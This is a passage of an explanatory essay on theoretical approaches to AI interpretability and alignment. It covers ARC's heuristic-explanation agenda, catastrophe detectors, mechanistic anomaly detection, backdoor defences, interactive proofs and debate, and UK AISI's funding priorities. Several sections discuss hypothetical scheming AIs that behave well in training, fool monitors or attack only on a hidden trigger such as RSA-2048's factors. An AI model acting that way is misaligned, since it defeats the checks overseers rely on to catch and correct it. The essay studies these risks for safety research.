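The reply is weaker when people use an explanation to predict what a network will do in new situations. All the explanations of the XOR network agree on its four possible inputs, so choosing the wrong one does no harm there. But nobody can test a language model on every input, and two explanations that fit all the tested inputs could disagree about an untested one, or about what will happen after further training. Someone who claims to have found *the* subnetwork circuit behind a behaviour is making such predictions, so they need evidence against the alternatives, not just a test showing that this one reproduces the behaviour.

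### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Theory can also rule out some explanations before anyone examines the weights. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can include only a limited number of sequential steps, however long the input is.

Suppose a model reads a description of five cups and a series of swaps, then says where a ball under one of the cups ends up. A researcher might propose that the model updates the ball's position after each swap, using a new layer every time. A model with 30 layers can't track 1,000 swaps this way, but it could still find the ball by another method. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps.

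If a transformer computes with numbers of only about log n bits on an input of length n, its computation belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that Boolean circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can also check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Tracking five cups through any number of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve the cup problem for every input length in a single pass.

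Any claim that a transformer has learned a fully general method for such a problem would then be false, however well the model does on short examples. The theorem doesn't establish the length at which the model will start to fail, and it applies only to a single pass. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap gets a new pass for every token it writes, so it can follow the swaps one at a time.

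## Competing standards for progress, and the objections to them

A theorem about the cup problem can refute an explanation of a transformer without explaining how any transformer works. Whether that counts as progress depends on what we want from theory. Researchers have proposed or implied at least five standards, and a result can meet any one of them while leaving us with about as little understanding of the network as before.

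### Five standards and their loopholes

The most general standard is to settle a conjecture about explanations. UK AISI asks theorists to prove ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. Aaronson doubts the conjecture, but thinks we would learn something new about the prospects for interpretability from either a proof or a disproof. However, the conjecture is only about whether suitable advice exists. If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, but knowing that would not show us how to explain a circuit.

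Gross and colleagues look for a short proof with a tight bound. Yet one of their tightest proofs uses only a partial explanation of the model. It relies on little more than the fact that attention takes an average, and treats most of what the weights do as numbers to look up.

ARC wants to outperform random sampling on trained networks. Jacob Hilton presents this goal in the talk *Low probability estimation*. It could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outsider's introduction, contrasts it with looser goals such as completely reverse-engineering a network. But the matching sampling principle still depends on the undefined word "mechanistic".

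ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, proposes as a rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole model, its parts, and anything calculated from them. An estimator may still check randomly chosen cases, as long as it doesn't generalise from the result.

This rule seems to forbid part of 504aldo's contest entry, which took some of its numbers from an unexplained pattern in eight other networks. A program can therefore beat sampling by a wide margin without fully meeting ARC's standard.

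Goldwasser, Christiano and their colleagues want a guaranteed defence against hidden behaviour. UK AISI specifically asks researchers to find a natural class of functions that a fast algorithm can defend against backdoors but can't learn from examples. A defender can meet this standard without understanding the model, which is acceptable to someone who only wants safety. For example, one method corrects a model's answers by querying it at random points and doesn't use its weights.

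The last standard is that a theorem should change what empirical researchers do. UK AISI implies this standard by asking when people can trust their interpretability tools. The stricter definition of a feature from Hänni and colleagues would meet it if others adopted the definition. But a theorem can change practice even when its assumptions fail. Chen and colleagues used theory to design a new way of training sparse autoencoders, although language probably violates their condition on how often features occur together. If the method works on language models, the theorem may not explain why.

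### Harm has no formal definition

A proof that a network never does something bad requires a mathematical definition of the bad thing. Aaronson raises this problem about debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. When OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team hoped that theorems about interactive proofs would show how a weak but trustworthy verifier could force a powerful AI to tell the truth. Those theorems start from a precise mathematical statement, and nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". Aaronson suggests that finding it may be 90% of the problem, though he still hopes something will come of the idea.

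ARC would replace the definition with a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each output as catastrophic or not. It might consist of several language models that analyze an output at length. "The detector raises an alarm" is then a formal event whose probability one can estimate. During training, one process would search for input distributions that make alarms more likely, while another would change the model to make alarms rarer.

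ARC admits that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. The estimator might then work perfectly and give a correct, very low estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm. ARC hopes to solve this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which should flag outputs that pass the detector for an unusual reason. However, according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. The most neglected part of the agenda, according to the same account, is the question of what to align a model to.

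David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises the same difficulty as Filan's coup example. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines an AI that guards a diamond and met only ordinary burglaries in training. When a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots, the AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. Flagging this would be a false alarm, but a monitor that counts the AI's response as happening for "the usual reason" may also accept an attack by a scheming AI, which behaved well in training only because that helped it gain power.

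ARC's proposed solution relies on half-finished tampering leaving traces. If we delete half of an honest AI's actions, the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will all show the same thing. If the AI is dishonest, the same deletion may leave some cameras showing a fake diamond and others showing an empty vault. Matolcsi likes the idea but points out that the robber might attack the cameras too. With half of the honest AI's defences deleted, the robber could reach only some cameras, and the pictures would disagree even though the AI did nothing wrong. He reports that ARC accepted this objection and had no answer to it.

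A slow, trustworthy model could determine which outputs are bad, but Matolcsi doubts it would help anyone detect them quickly. His example is a chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game, which would take an astronomical amount of time. A fast neural network might usually choose the same moves, but its activations needn't resemble any part of that search. The slow program would therefore define what counts as a deliberately bad move without showing where in the network to look for one.

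### From random networks to models of the world

ARC has not yet taken what it calls the inductive step, from random networks to trained ones. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* says that researchers there don't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

It illustrates what advice might look like with AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without data from human games. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and the random seed specifies every weight, but running that program means repeating the training. Useful advice might therefore be a series of longer programs that take less and less time to run.

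Training data makes most other models even harder to explain, which is Matolcsi's main objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network can explain why the text did. So an explanation has to accept some facts without explaining them. But if it may accept any regularity without explanation, it can also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which is what needs explaining.

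Demanding more explanation can instead lead an algorithm to explain the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm that looks for the deepest explanation might use all its compute rediscovering gravity and never explain why the model behaves well. Matolcsi thought ARC needed a way to direct effort to the right questions, but had no idea how to build one.

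ARC's position has since changed. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC says that ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should predict how much less likely a chess network is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than playing out games would. A network with a trillion weights would get one explanation of about a trillion numbers, which should help with any typical question about the network. The estimator would handle unimportant details by computing for longer, so nobody would have to choose in advance which details to explain.

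Under this plan, unexplained facts can come only from the data, and simple facts are preferable. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts should exclude it. ARC would treat outside tools similarly, for instance by learning from experience that a calculator gives correct answers.

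This is a better answer than Matolcsi got while he was at ARC, mainly because its failure would be visible. If ARC can't predict the results of a chess network, it can't blame the data. According to the reply, however, work on separating facts about the data from facts about the model can wait until the purely computational case succeeds. Another ARC researcher had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid this question. Matolcsi replied to the 2026 update that he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in detail.

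Rare events show why the data matter. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt has three properties at once, each of which occurs in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. But people who write prompts with one of the properties may tend to include the others, and the model's weights may contain no information about that correlation.

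He also describes an AI that attacks only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Nobody can put those factors in a test, so they have a negligible probability under any distribution that developers can build. Even a perfect estimate of the attack's probability would then be too small to affect training. ARC accepts that its method must also work for distributions that nobody can sample from.

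Matolcsi also complained that ARC's early method for rare outputs had performed worse than importance sampling. Wu and colleagues later showed an advantage over ordinary sampling on random networks, but this doesn't resolve the complaint, because the early method had already outperformed ordinary sampling.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, divides the agenda into two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the agenda fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi would give the agenda much lower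 odds, but both expect it to fail and disagree mainly about whether the chance is worth taking.

### Explanations that nobody can read

Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of the field, says that success should lead to "human-legible" alignment methods. The explanations themselves may not be human-legible, since ARC intends them for an algorithm, not people.

This limits what a person can do with the result. Suppose an estimator estimates that a model will cause a catastrophe once in a billion uses. A developer who doubts the figure can't read the explanation to see which assumptions the figure depends on. They could check the estimator against sampling for common events, but it is most useful for events too rare to sample. In the version of the principle where the explanation grows during training, the estimator also uses its advice without verifying it.

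ARC answers that a theorem would guarantee the estimates' accuracy on average over training runs, and that networks are probably too complex for any full explanation to be readable. That seems reasonable if the theorem exists and its assumptions hold for the model. People would still have to rely on a number when they might prefer an explanation, for instance if they had to decide how to repair the model.

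### Whether partial understanding is enough

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems. On these problems, researchers can measure whether a method helps and compare it with simpler methods.

In Liu and Yang's 2026 experiment, GPT-6 Astra did equally well with and without the weights of small medical networks. Such comparisons are useful because someone who tests only with the weights might credit them with a success that ordinary queries could achieve.

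*Returning to ARC* makes the case for trying a more ambitious approach. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Partial understanding might reveal that a model is misaligned, but developers might then have no good way to fix it. He wants explanations reliable enough to train against.

ARC has also argued that whatever blocks its own plans will probably block mechanistic interpretability too. If so, mechanistic interpretability is not an easier route to the same goal. The argument is weaker against people with a smaller goal, such as catching some failures that other tests miss.

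### Checking answers instead of weights

Another option is to check the model's outputs without examining its weights. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may be very powerful and may give false answers. Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised a protocol for checking how many settings of the variables make a formula true.

Take the two-clause formula used earlier, (x OR y OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT y OR z), which is true for 6 of the 8 settings. Suppose the prover claims that the number is 5. The verifier rewrites the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false:

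[1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z)] × [1 − xy(1 − z)].

1. The verifier asks for the total over all settings of x and y, with z left as an unknown. The correct reply is 2 + 2z, which gives 2 when z = 0 and 4 when z = 1, or 6 altogether.
2. To defend its claim, the prover has to send something that adds up to 5, such as 1 + 3z.
3. The verifier picks a random value for z, such as 10. The correct total is now 22, but the prover has to defend 31.
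4. They do the same for x and then y. Finally, the verifier calculates the polynomial at the chosen point and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. Here, 1 + 3z equals 2 + 2z only at z = 1. If the verifier chooses from a large enough range, a false claim almost certainly stays false until the end, when the verifier catches it. With 100 variables, the check takes about 100 rounds, while direct counting would take about 10³⁰ steps.

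After a suitable conversion, the protocol can also show that a Boolean circuit never outputs 1. Such claims probably have no short written proofs in general, so being able to ask random questions helps a great deal. The theorem IP = PSPACE extends this to every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with polynomial memory. But an honest prover may need exponential time to work out its replies, which a real AI system won't have.

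In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained a model to prove to a verifier that its answers were correct. They tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For example, to prove that 12 is the answer for 84 and 60, it is enough for the model to supply 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must then divide 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12.

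A verifier like this rejects wrong answers on every input, regardless of how the model works internally. The model only has to succeed on most inputs, and when it fails, the user gets no verified answer. The method requires a task whose correct answers can be formally defined and quickly checked, which rules out most of what people ask language models to do. A model could also prove all its arithmetic correct and still cause harm elsewhere.

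Debate is meant to extend the idea to questions that only people can judge, but its guarantees are weaker. UK AISI notes that in one recent version, prover-estimator debate, a property such as honesty holds in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is 1/1,000, a million decisions could include 1,000 exceptions, and in a high-stakes setting one exception might be enough to cause serious harm. The guarantee also applies only if training gets close enough to an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. UK AISI also lists as difficulties human judges who repeatedly make the same mistakes and a proof that relies on an exponential-time algorithm.

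### What funders ask of theorists

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on the risks of misaligned AI. The fund has about £27 million, of which £5.6 million comes from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). AISI received over 800 applications in the first round and chose 60 projects. According to AISI, grants awarded in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

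The fund doesn't commit to any one standard. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or how to design systems that don't attempt them, and it accepts projects ranging from pure theory to experiments. It would welcome an algorithm for estimating the probability of rare events even if the algorithm were far too slow to use. It also wants formal definitions of honesty, so that a debate that can't find the correct answer might at least return the model's genuine best guess.

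One of UK AISI's open problems concerns networks that are only partly understood. Suppose interpretability reveals a network's overall plan as a small Boolean circuit, but some of the steps are subroutines that nobody understands. Most encryption needs large circuits, so the question is whether backdoors would still be hard to detect in such a network. An answer could show how much partial understanding helps against someone trying to hide something.

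AI systems help with some of this work. Language models wrote much of the code for the estimation contest, where they had a score to improve. *Returning to ARC* says that ARC's researchers use AI extensively and that ARC is hiring someone to automate more of its work, but it doesn't credit an AI system with proving any particular theorem. A system that writes formal proofs needs an exact statement to prove. The no-coincidence conjecture is stated exactly, though ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it. The matching sampling principle can't be stated exactly until somebody defines "mechanistic", and anomaly detection still lacks even a rough conjecture.
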